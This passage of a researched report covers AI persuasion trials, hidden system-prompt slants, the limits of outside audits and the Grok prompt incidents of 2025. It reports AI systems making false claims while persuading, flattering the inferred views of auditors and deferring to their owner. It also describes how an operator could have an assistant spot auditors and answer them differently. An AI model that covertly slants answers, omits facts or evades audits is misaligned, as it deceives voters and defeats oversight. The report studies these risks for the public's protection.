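In other comparisons too, gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Fabrication did not seem to make models more persuasive, because one model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but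 persuaded people no better. The inaccuracies probably arise because models run short of true facts when they try to include more of them. An operator could therefore slant an assistant's answers by selecting true facts, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

The number of claims also explains most of AI's advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and earned bonuses for success, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. A model limited to human speed and length did no better than the debaters.

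The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore conclude that accuracy will depend more on the companies that build and deploy the models than on the audience. They also point out that even if rival campaigns all had the best models, the companies supplying them could still decide which positions the models would argue for.

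### A hidden slant in an assistant that people use for other things

In all of these trials, people discussed politics because someone paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation much closer to a secret order from an owner. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and ran it on two commercial-grade models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

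The first group's assistant had a secret instruction in its system prompt to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The second group used the assistant without the instruction. The third group also used it without the instruction, then at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money.

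The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions in a group differ. A shift of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the group past roughly 14 percent of the others, and a shift of 0.034 past about 1 percent. In a ballot measure on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden instruction by 1, though the instruction's true effect could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

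This is partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open debate. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the others, but they changed their minds no more.

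Users in the first group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the second group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used it just as much during the eight weeks, so any loss of business would have come later.

This is the best evidence that one edited sentence in a system prompt would not sway a country. But the trial tested slant in which the assistant brings up a subject the user did not ask about. An owner who wanted to help a candidate could do more by slanting the answers to people who ask about that candidate. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to this case. During the third week they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which for half of them had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the main trial.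 The participants had not chosen the subject, but they were asking about it and did not know that the answers were slanted.

In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

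### How long the shift lasts

Several teams questioned their participants again weeks or months later.

| Trial | Effect at first | Effect later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Rand and colleagues: US presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | About a third remained | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): British policy issues, conversations with GPT-4o | Not comparable across conversations | 36 to 42 percent remained | 1 month |
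| Velez and colleagues: hidden praise of social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 3 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be zero | 5 to 10 months |

More than half of the effect of a conversation can disappear within a month, and most of it within a year. Some of it lasts, which makes it unlikely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Effects on behaviour seem to fade as well. In the same 2026 study, a conversation with an AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as one with a professional fundraiser, but neither had a detectable effect when participants got another chance to give about four and a half months later.

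An owner who understood this would wait until shortly before polling day to slant the answers. Editing the system prompt would suit that plan, and outsiders would have little time to discover the change and warn voters.

### Feeds and rankings that decide what people see

An assistant that searches the web also chooses which reporting its users read. Experiments on social media feeds and search results are the closest tests of this power, because ranking changes what people see without adding any argument.

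In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and one selected by an algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties did not change.

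Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no such effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. If people likewise keep using the sources an assistant recommends, correcting an exposed slant would not quickly undo its influence. The slant on X may have arisen without anyone ordering it. Gauthier and colleagues ran the experiment about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and cite earlier research that found a tilt towards right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners.

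Other feed experiments have found smaller effects. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a large trial that replaced the algorithmic feed on both platforms with a chronological one. They found no detectable change in political attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Their five alternative rankings promoted, for example, posts that supporters of both parties would value. Hostility between the parties' supporters fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth, and knowledge of the news did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform made the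 same change itself.

Search results appear to matter more. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) cites experiments in which rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the voting intentions of up to 20 percent of undecided voters. The 20 percent figure comes from the most responsive cases, and undecided voters are the easiest to move. But people who search for a candidate's name resemble voters who ask an assistant, because both have raised the subject themselves.

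### Television channels and real votes

Studies of television can measure how whole towns voted, which no chatbot trial has yet done. Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, started in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had introduced it in 20 percent of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) argue that chance largely determined which towns received the channel, after accounting for known differences between them. They compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it.

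Most people in those towns did not watch Fox, so the effect on its audience must have been much larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measure the audience. In their later work *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, their main estimate is 4 to 8 percent. That is close to the one in 25 Americans who changed their voting intention after a chat with a partisan model, but the Fox estimate is based on votes cast rather than intentions, and viewers could have switched channels at any time.

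Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used cable channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affects voting. People watch a channel more when it sits near the start of the cable line-up, and the line-up varies from place to place for reasons that have little to do with politics. Where Fox's position led people to watch it for two and a half more minutes a week, the Republican vote rose by 0.3 points. The effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as more people watched and the channel moved further right. Fox could also have attracted a larger audience with much more centrist coverage, so the risk of losing viewers did not keep it near the centre. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that, according to their model, removing one cable news channel entirely could change vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. Nobody has observed such a removal, so this estimate depends on the model.

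Studies of television ownership and reception elsewhere give similar results. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared parts of Italy that received Silvio Berlusconi's private television network early in the 1980s with parts that received it later. People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, when it first ran, and the difference lasted for five elections. At first the network showed almost nothing but entertainment, so an owner may benefit from a large audience long before slanting any news. In the United States, Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied local stations that Sinclair, a large station owner, bought in 2017. After the purchase, the stations' coverage quickly shifted from local to national politics and moved to the right, while their audiences shrank only slightly. Martin and McCrain did not measure votes.

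### How many votes a slant could change

Consider a country in which 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Half the voters learn about the election from one assistant, and its operator wants the other candidate to win. Suppose that 40 percent of those users would otherwise vote for the leader and are open to persuasion. Suppose also that the assistant changes the votes of 4 in every 100 of them, which is the rate at which Americans in the Nature experiment changed their voting intentions. The number of changed votes is

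10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 80,000

Each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives it to the other candidate, so the margin shifts by 160,000 and the operator's candidate wins by 60,000. The next table varies only the share of voters who use the assistant. Its last column assumes that only a third of the effect lasts until polling day.

| Share of voters who use the assistant | Votes changed | Movement in the margin | Movement if a third of the effect lasts |
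|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 12,800 | 25,600 | 8,500 |
| 25 percent | 40,000 | 80,000 | 26,700 |
| 50 percent | 80,000 | 160,000 | 53,300 |
| 80 percent | 128,000 | 256,000 | 85,300 |

The first row matches Pew's October 2026 figure for Americans who used chatbots for election information, although those people were spread across several companies' chatbots. The operator can overturn the 1-point lead once the assistant reaches about 31 percent of voters. If the effect has faded to a third of its original size, the assistant has to reach about 94 percent.

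A hidden instruction like the one Velez and colleagues tested would do less. With a shift of 1 in 100 instead of 4, an assistant that reached 80 percent of voters would move the margin by 64,000 votes, too few to change this result. But their range of uncertainty extends to 3.7, almost the 4 in the example. Some elections are also much closer than one point. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

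The 40 percent is the weakest input in this calculation, since no experiment establishes what share of an assistant's users are open to persuasion. The inputs are multiplied together, so if the true figure is 20 percent, every number in the table halves.

### The case for small effects, and how much of it depends on rivals

Many political scientists expect AI to change few votes. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects people had predicted from generative AI did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. The Reuters Institute's summary of that work, *Generative AI and elections*, stresses how hard mass persuasion is. Field research on campaigns supports this expectation, and Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point.

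Sceptics explain these small effects partly by competition between messages. When both parties advertise, each side's ads offset much of the other's effect, and Vargiu and Nai note that voters outside a laboratory meet many contrasting messages. A dominant assistant with a slant would present one side's case without the other's reply. Voters would still hear from their families and the candidates, but these are poor sources on a complicated question such as pension reform.

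The sceptics' point about rarity would also be weaker if the assistant had replaced newspapers and television. Elections take up about 0.5 percent of conversations with Claude, probably in part because Americans can read about them elsewhere. If they couldn't, people who wanted to know anything about a candidate would have to ask the assistant. They would then be like the participants who discussed social media, on whom the hidden slant had about five times as much effect as on people who never raised the subject. Paid trials exaggerate how long people will stay attentive, but they would be less misleading about who is exposed.

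Warnings also protect people from persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk with a model that argued against a misconception they held. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after a mild warning that the model was politically biased and by 0.86 after a strong one, so the warnings cut the effect by 23 and 28 percent. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short general warning before the conversation also helped. In ordinary life, such warnings come from journalists, opposition parties and rival companies. If most voters heard them only through the assistant, its operator could decide how prominently to report them.

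No experiment has tested the main danger in Besley and Prat's theory, which is that voters never hear about a scandal. Researchers have instructed models to add arguments and compared the results with a neutral conversation, but they have not withheld a true and damaging story from people who had no other way to learn of it. Omission is harder for users to detect than a bad argument, and it does not require the assistant to persuade anyone, because a voter who never learns that a minister took bribes votes as before. Small effects in persuasion trials are therefore weak evidence of how much an operator could achieve by leaving things out.

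Some of the sceptics' reasons would hold even if the assistant had no rivals. Firm party loyalties resist argument from any source, and seven weeks of X's algorithm changed people's views on Ukraine but not which party they supported. In the hidden campaign for or against basic income, weekly surveys showed no sign that repetition moved opinions further as the eight weeks went on. Fox News and Berlusconi's network had years to build their influence, but no one has followed the users of a slanted assistant for longer than a few months.

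## What outside testing of chatbots can and cannot detect

Outsiders can seldom read an assistant's prompts or training data, but anyone can ask it questions. In an audit, researchers send a system controlled questions and analyse the answers. Researchers have used audits to find slants, refusals and sudden changes in widely used assistants, but have rarely established the causes.

### How researchers build an audit

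Researchers first have to decide what to ask. Many use quizzes written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic scale and a social one. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe AI Watchman, a system they built to track refusals. They took 401 topics from the subjects that the Pew Research Center studies, added 20 that Chinese censors often suppress, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. AI Watchman sends each page to a model after the words "repeat after me" and records whether the model complies. Wikipedia pages are neutral in tone and contain little that rules against abuse should block, so a refusal probably has something to do with the subject.

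Testers must also decide how to reach the assistant. On an ordinary account, earlier conversations may shape the answers. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, opened a new chat window for every question and switched off memory where they could. Other teams use the API, the connection that companies sell to software developers, which is easier to automate but does not give exactly what a voter sees. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT this way, so Dai and colleagues approximated it by combining the underlying model's answers with the results of OpenAI's moderation filter. An API request also lacks the system prompt that the operator writes for its own app. If the owner added a sentence about a candidate to that prompt, an audit through the API would miss it.

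Finally, researchers have to code the answers, or sort them into categories they can count. This is easy with multiple-choice questions. For free text, they use human raters, a second model or a list of phrases. AI Watchman searches for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and the team had to write an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. A phrase list also misses evasions. In April 2025, DeepSeek responded to Wikipedia's page on Taiwan with a different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman leaves such answers out of its refusal rate. GPT-5 often offers a "neutral" summary where GPT-4.1 would have refused, so the refusal count can fall even if users learn no more.

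### Why one run misleads

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a refusal now and an answer a minute later. In September 2025 Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, and it refused 75 times. A test that sent the page only once would have had a one in four chance of missing the problem.

Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler advise repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a question half the time, the margin of error after n runs is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). The table applies this formula, and its last column shows how easily an auditor could miss an operator who slants one answer in 20.

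| Runs of one question | Margin of error for a refusal rate of 50 percent | Chance of never seeing the slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No useful estimate | 95 percent |
| 3 | No useful estimate | 86 percent |
| 15 | 25 points | 46 percent |
| 25 | 20 points | 28 percent |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.6 percent |

Even with 25 runs of a question, testers cannot reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 50 percent from one of 60 percent. An average over hundreds of questions is much more precise, but it measures the assistant's general tendency and reveals little about how it treats any one candidate.

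Repeating tests is also expensive. AI Watchman sends each page only once per round. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees. Sending each page 20 times would raise that to $224,000 to $286,000, before adding other assistants or languages.

### Which way the assistants lean

American conservatives complain that mainstream assistants lean left, and most outside tests support that claim. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises earlier studies. In one, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most answered left of centre. In another, 76 percent of 43 models preferred the Democrat in the 2024 presidential race. The Washington Post tested the leading chatbots on contested questions and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments,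 according to WOAI's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026). The Israeli site Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026) reports that 80 percent of ChatGPT's answers presented positions associated with the left.

Brookings gave the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz to seven chatbots, three times each. Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered came out left of centre, and the researchers found no sign that the companies had moved them right to please the Trump administration, except in Grok's case. Grok had shifted right on the Political Compass but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything, but it changed its answer between runs on 42.5 percent of the questions. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited only a few outlets,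 all conservative, and still scored on the left, so restricting an assistant's sources evidently does not guarantee that its answers will share their politics.

Political quizzes given to a chatbot measure its response to a particular kind of questioner. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put three standard sets of questions to six models and varied only how the asker introduced themselves. For 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, they measured whether each answer was closer to the typical Democrat's or Republican's.

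| How the asker introduced themselves | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70 to 77 percent |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85 to 93 percent |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14 to 43 percent |

The models seem to answer an anonymous quiz as if the person asking wants liberal answers. When asked who was probably questioning them, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted, they picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's account of itself may not describe how it produces answers. Even if sycophancy contributes to the lean, people who say nothing about their politics probably still get left-leaning replies to questions like these, because introducing the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American"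 changed the answers very little. Repeating the main experiment also made little difference, because the models usually chose the same option each time.

The bias a test finds also depends on the task. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write more than 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favoured no single party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was the most neutral, and Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish centre is well to the left of the American one on some issues, such as public health care, so the same answer could count as centrist in Sweden and liberal in the United States. The difference between results from quizzes and writing tasks fits the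 subtitle of *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which calls political bias in language models "instrument-dependent".

An assistant that remembers a user's politics could behave like the models whose prompts included "as a conservative Republican", and its answers would then not match the score from an audit that uses a fresh account. Reports of a model's slant should therefore include how much the slant changes with the asker, as Törnberg and Schimmel recommend.

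### Chinese models and state-controlled media

The clearest differences between assistants are in what they refuse to discuss. In AI Watchman's tests, DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of the pages on topics sensitive in China, such as the persecution of the Uyghurs, while GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 percent and GPT-5 0.4 percent. Refusals can also depend on the language of the question. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Taiwan page in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but complied in Russian.

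The cause of Chinese chatbots' refusals is easier to identify than usual because China publishes regulations requiring generated content to reflect "core socialist values". *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that companies must restrict politically sensitive material. An error message reading "Content Exists Risk" suggests that an output filter produces some of the refusals.

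Governments can also influence models that they do not regulate. Waight and colleagues found news scripted by the Chinese state in open training data and looked for its effects in commercial assistants. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, then chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

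The team then compared answers about 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, assistants described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the analysis for 38 countries with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tilt. Larger models reproduced phrases from Chinese state media from memory more often than the older ones did.

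A comparison of countries cannot prove that state media caused the tilt. Journalists in free countries often criticise their own governments, which could make local-language answers there less flattering even without propaganda elsewhere. This may also help explain why chatbots criticised Western leaders more than autocrats in a study covered by Euronews (*AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds*, 2026). The training experiment by Waight and colleagues is better evidence of cause. Training on scripted news made an open model more favourable to the Chinese government than training on other Chinese state media on similar subjects or on ordinary Chinese web pages. The effect carried over to questions in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, whose writing shares some characters with Chinese.

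A government that controls its country's press may therefore bias a foreign assistant's answers without contacting the company that runs the assistant. Audits that send questions without web search would also miss a second route, in which the assistant finds state media while answering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tests that route.

### Mistakes that lean one way

An assistant's errors can also slant the news. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, gave four models 21,727 American political news articles and asked one question about each, to be answered only from the article. They used software to find sentences in the answers that the article did not support, called hallucinations, and a classifier to label those sentences left-leaning or right-leaning.

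Depending on the model, 7.8 to 21.3 percent of sentences were unsupported. Of those the team classified, 67.5 percent leaned left, and the share was still 63.2 percent when the article came from a right-leaning outlet. Most of these errors occurred where the model's prediction of the next word was uncertain, which suggests that the models were filling gaps with whatever their training made most likely. A reader who asked for a summary of a conservative newspaper could therefore get liberal claims that the newspaper never made, even if nobody had instructed the assistant to add them.

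The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The classifier scored 0.74 out of a possible 1, and Wang and colleagues could not rule out that it recognised one side better than the other. It also had to label every sentence left or right, even those with no political content. Three of the four models were small, and all were much weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026, so current assistants probably make fewer errors, though the remaining errors could still lean the same way.

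### Neutral, accurate or broad

Companies also test themselves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and measures this with about 500 prompts of its own. Anthropic, which aims for even-handedness, gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as arguments for and against the same policy, and has a second model grade whether both got equally good help. These tests are closer to real use than a quiz, and OpenAI points out that people rarely ask chatbots quiz-style questions.

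Brookings accepts the criticism of quizzes but objects that outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed their tests, whether a model could game them, or whether the tests measure the same thing. This objection applies more to OpenAI, which did not publish enough for others to repeat its work, than to Anthropic, which released its evaluation as open-source code. But a company that publishes its code still chooses the questions and can train its model on similar ones. An outside team could remove some of that advantage by using Anthropic's code with new questions and sending them to the consumer app.

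The companies and their critics also disagree about what a good score would mean. Equal treatment of both sides is easy to understand and measure, but it assumes that both sides deserve the same treatment on every question. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality serves the public when misinformation is more common on one side, and they cite research in which training models to be truthful pushed them left. *LLM Civic Discourse*, from Penn Mediated, a University of Pennsylvania centre that Engler directs, reports that some researchers consider neutrality "an ill-posed and potentially harmful goal". Conservatives have reason to be suspicious of this argument, since it lets developers explain a left lean as a by-product of getting the facts right, and it is more convincing about who won an election than about how high taxes should be.

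Testers can check the accuracy of answers against a record. In late 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard asked ten leading models about false claims in the news, and they presented the claims as true 35 percent of the time, according to Metaxa and Engler. But accuracy tests would miss a slant created by selecting true facts. A third option is breadth, where an assistant summarises several views on abortion or immigration and lets the user decide. Someone still has to choose which views are reasonable enough to include, and that judgement can be as partisan as a direct answer.

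All three can miss capture that works through refusals. Gemini refused every question in the Brookings quizzes, so nobody could accuse it of taking sides there. An assistant that refused to discuss either a minister's bribes or the opposition's would look neutral and say nothing false, but it would also give the minister the silence that a corrupt government pays for in Besley and Prat's model.

### Sudden changes and the search for a cause

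Researchers can avoid much of this argument by comparing an assistant's answers with its own earlier ones. Longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions at regular intervals, reveals changes even when people disagree about the right answer. Most audits are one-off studies, so they cannot detect such changes.

AI Watchman recorded two notable changes in 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's image in the world rose from 20 to 60 percent, while its refusal rates on related topics hardly changed. News outlets were then covering negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and passed it on 3 September. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached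 30 percent the following week. OpenAI had announced no policy change on either subject.

The percentages are based on small counts. Dai and colleagues collected roughly ten pages for each topic, and the 20 percent for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". So they checked whether chance could explain the abortion results by sending GPT-4.1 four pages 100 times each.

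| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (an unrelated page, for comparison) | 0 |

In the other 12 runs of "Abortion", the model did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the page. Random variation cannot produce this pattern, and the team concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased. The Israel finding comes from one run of each page, and Metaxa and Engler say only that those refusals "may have" risen substantially.

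Neither case shows that OpenAI reacted to politics. GPT-5's refusals mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages", so an engineer could have tightened a general rule on medical advice and accidentally affected the abortion pages. An update could also have slightly shifted many borderline decisions, with the largest effects on pages already close to the threshold for refusal. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems because AI Watchman tracks 52 categories on several models, and at least one category is nearly always in the news. OpenAI may still have responded deliberately to the Texas bill. GPT-5's refusals returned to their earlier level a week later, which is equally consistent with a reversed decision or a fixed fault.

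Comparing models narrows the possible explanations a little. GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation filter did not become stricter about Israel when GPT-4.1 did, which makes a company-wide order less likely. But Dai and colleagues point out that OpenAI may try new policies on one model first. To learn more, outsiders usually need an admission from the company, such as xAI's about Grok.

Auditors in a country with one dominant assistant could not check whether rival products had changed in the same week, and they would need records from before the slant began. The operator might also learn to recognise auditors. Models already identify standard quizzes as probably coming from researchers, and an operator could instruct its assistant to give those users balanced answers while slanting the rest. Repeating the questions would not expose this. Real conversations shared by volunteers could, but only if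 enough of them had asked about the slanted subject while the slant was in place.

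## Owners and employees who changed what a platform says about politics

Elon Musk's company xAI has publicly explained several of Grok's failures, which gives some evidence of who or what changed its answers. Grok is also unusually easy to observe because it replies in public when people tag it in posts on Musk's social network X, and in 2025 it would usually recite its system prompt to anyone who asked. If the same failures had happened in an assistant that answers privately, the public might never have heard of them.

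### Grok from February to July 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw in its displayed reasoning that its system prompt instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. According to Babuschkin, the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

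Babuschkin took this as proof that open prompts work, since users had caught the problem. Days earlier, Grok had told people that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and Babuschkin had publicly called that a terrible failure. An employee who saw this could easily have concluded that protecting the owner was part of the job. If Babuschkin's account is true, insider capture can start with staff guessing what an owner wants.

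Removing the line may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder, a news site about AI, suspects further training or some other hidden control. The change could also be due to chance, because The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* reports that Grok's answers about the two men had always varied with the wording of the question.

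At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. When people asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about organised killings of white farmers. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented the replies that day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed them. CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, and its answer was no.

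xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. It did not name the person or say what had happened to them, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks against unreviewed edits, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa and posted several the day after the incident. That made people suspect Musk, but nothing public shows that he made or ordered the edit.

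The edit may also have affected Grok's answers on subjects it was not aimed at. On 15 May Grok's output cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" may have caused this. X appears to have deleted Grok's replies about South Africa, so only people who had saved them could study them later.

In June, a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in the United States was deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", promised a fix, and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid vaccines killed millions. Around the 4 July weekend, xAI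 added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended its replies that evening and later apologised. In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update the night before had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed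 extremists who wrote to it. The explanation did not mention the new public instructions. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending politically correct people was not in any prompt xAI had published, so within two months the company had failed to keep its May promise to publish its prompts.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Journalists at the news agency AFP asked Grok about New York's mayoral race, SpaceDaily reports. It read the polls, checked Musk's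 posts, and remarked that the policies of the Democrat, Zohran Mamdani, could conflict with "Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, however, it did not refer to Musk.

A model can evidently defer to its owner without being instructed to. Grok 4's prompt did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), and added a sentence to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

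| Date in 2025 | What changed | What xAI blamed | Who noticed | Time in effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee acting alone | X users | Brief | Removed the line |
| 14 May | Grok raised "white genocide" unprompted | An unnamed person who bypassed review | X users and reporters | Less than two days | Restored the prompt; promised publication, more review and monitoring |
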